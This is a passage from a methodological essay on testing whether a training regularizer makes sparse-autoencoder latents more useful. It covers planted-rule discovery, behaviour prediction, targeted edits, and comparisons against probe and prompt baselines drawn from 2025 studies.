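Suppose investigators find 12 of 20 rules in regularized models and 8 of 20 in controls. With so few trials, chance could easily explain this difference of 20 percentage points, because its standard error is about 15 points if the trials are independent.

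Success would show that a regularizer helps people find behaviours of this kind. It wouldn't show that the latents match the model's features, because the evaluator knows the rule but not how the model represents it. Behaviour added by brief fine-tuning may also be easier to find than behaviour that developed gradually during pretraining. Planting several kinds of rule at different stages of training would make the test more realistic.

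### Testing what the latents are good for

The most practical tests measure whether someone can do more with the regularized model. One such test is predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did when they used a circuit to predict that their model would fail on long lists. The evaluator should record the predictions before running the model, and compare them with predictions from someone who has seen only the model's past answers.

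Suppose people with access to the latents predict 75% of the control's answers correctly and 85% of the regularized model's, while people who see only past answers predict 60% and 80%. The regularized model is easier to predict, but access to its latents adds only 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the control. Regularization may have made the model's behaviour simpler without making its latents more informative.

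Targeted edits test whether editing the latents can change one behaviour without affecting others. The evaluator should choose the latents on one set of prompts and measure the edit's effects on another, including any damage to unrelated answers. The regularized model's edits need to work better than those made with a frozen dictionary, a simple prompt or a direction found with labelled examples. Otherwise, the same control is available without a trained dictionary.

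Simple methods have been difficult to beat. Three pieces of work from 2025 tested dictionaries on ordinary models:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers trained on latents had no consistent advantage over good classifiers trained on raw activations, even when labelled data was scarce or unreliable.
- Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, found that prompting was better than dictionaries for steering, and that simple methods based on labelled examples were better for detecting concepts.
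- Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes were better than latents at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

SAEBench points the same way: Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods outperform dictionaries on several of its tasks.

A regularizer might change this by making the latents more useful. To find out, an evaluator would compare latents with simple methods on both the regularized model and the control. Comparing only the latents of the two models isn't enough, because the regularizer might improve probes and prompts just as much. If latents are 6 percentage points less accurate than a probe on the control but only 1 point less accurate on the regularized model, and the probe's accuracy is the same on both, the regularizer has made the latents more competitive.

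A dictionary can be useful even when a probe outperforms it. A probe needs examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, while a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. Planted behaviours are a better test of this kind of discovery than classification is. But if the claimed benefit of a regularizer is better detection or control of a known concept, the right baseline is a probe or a prompt.
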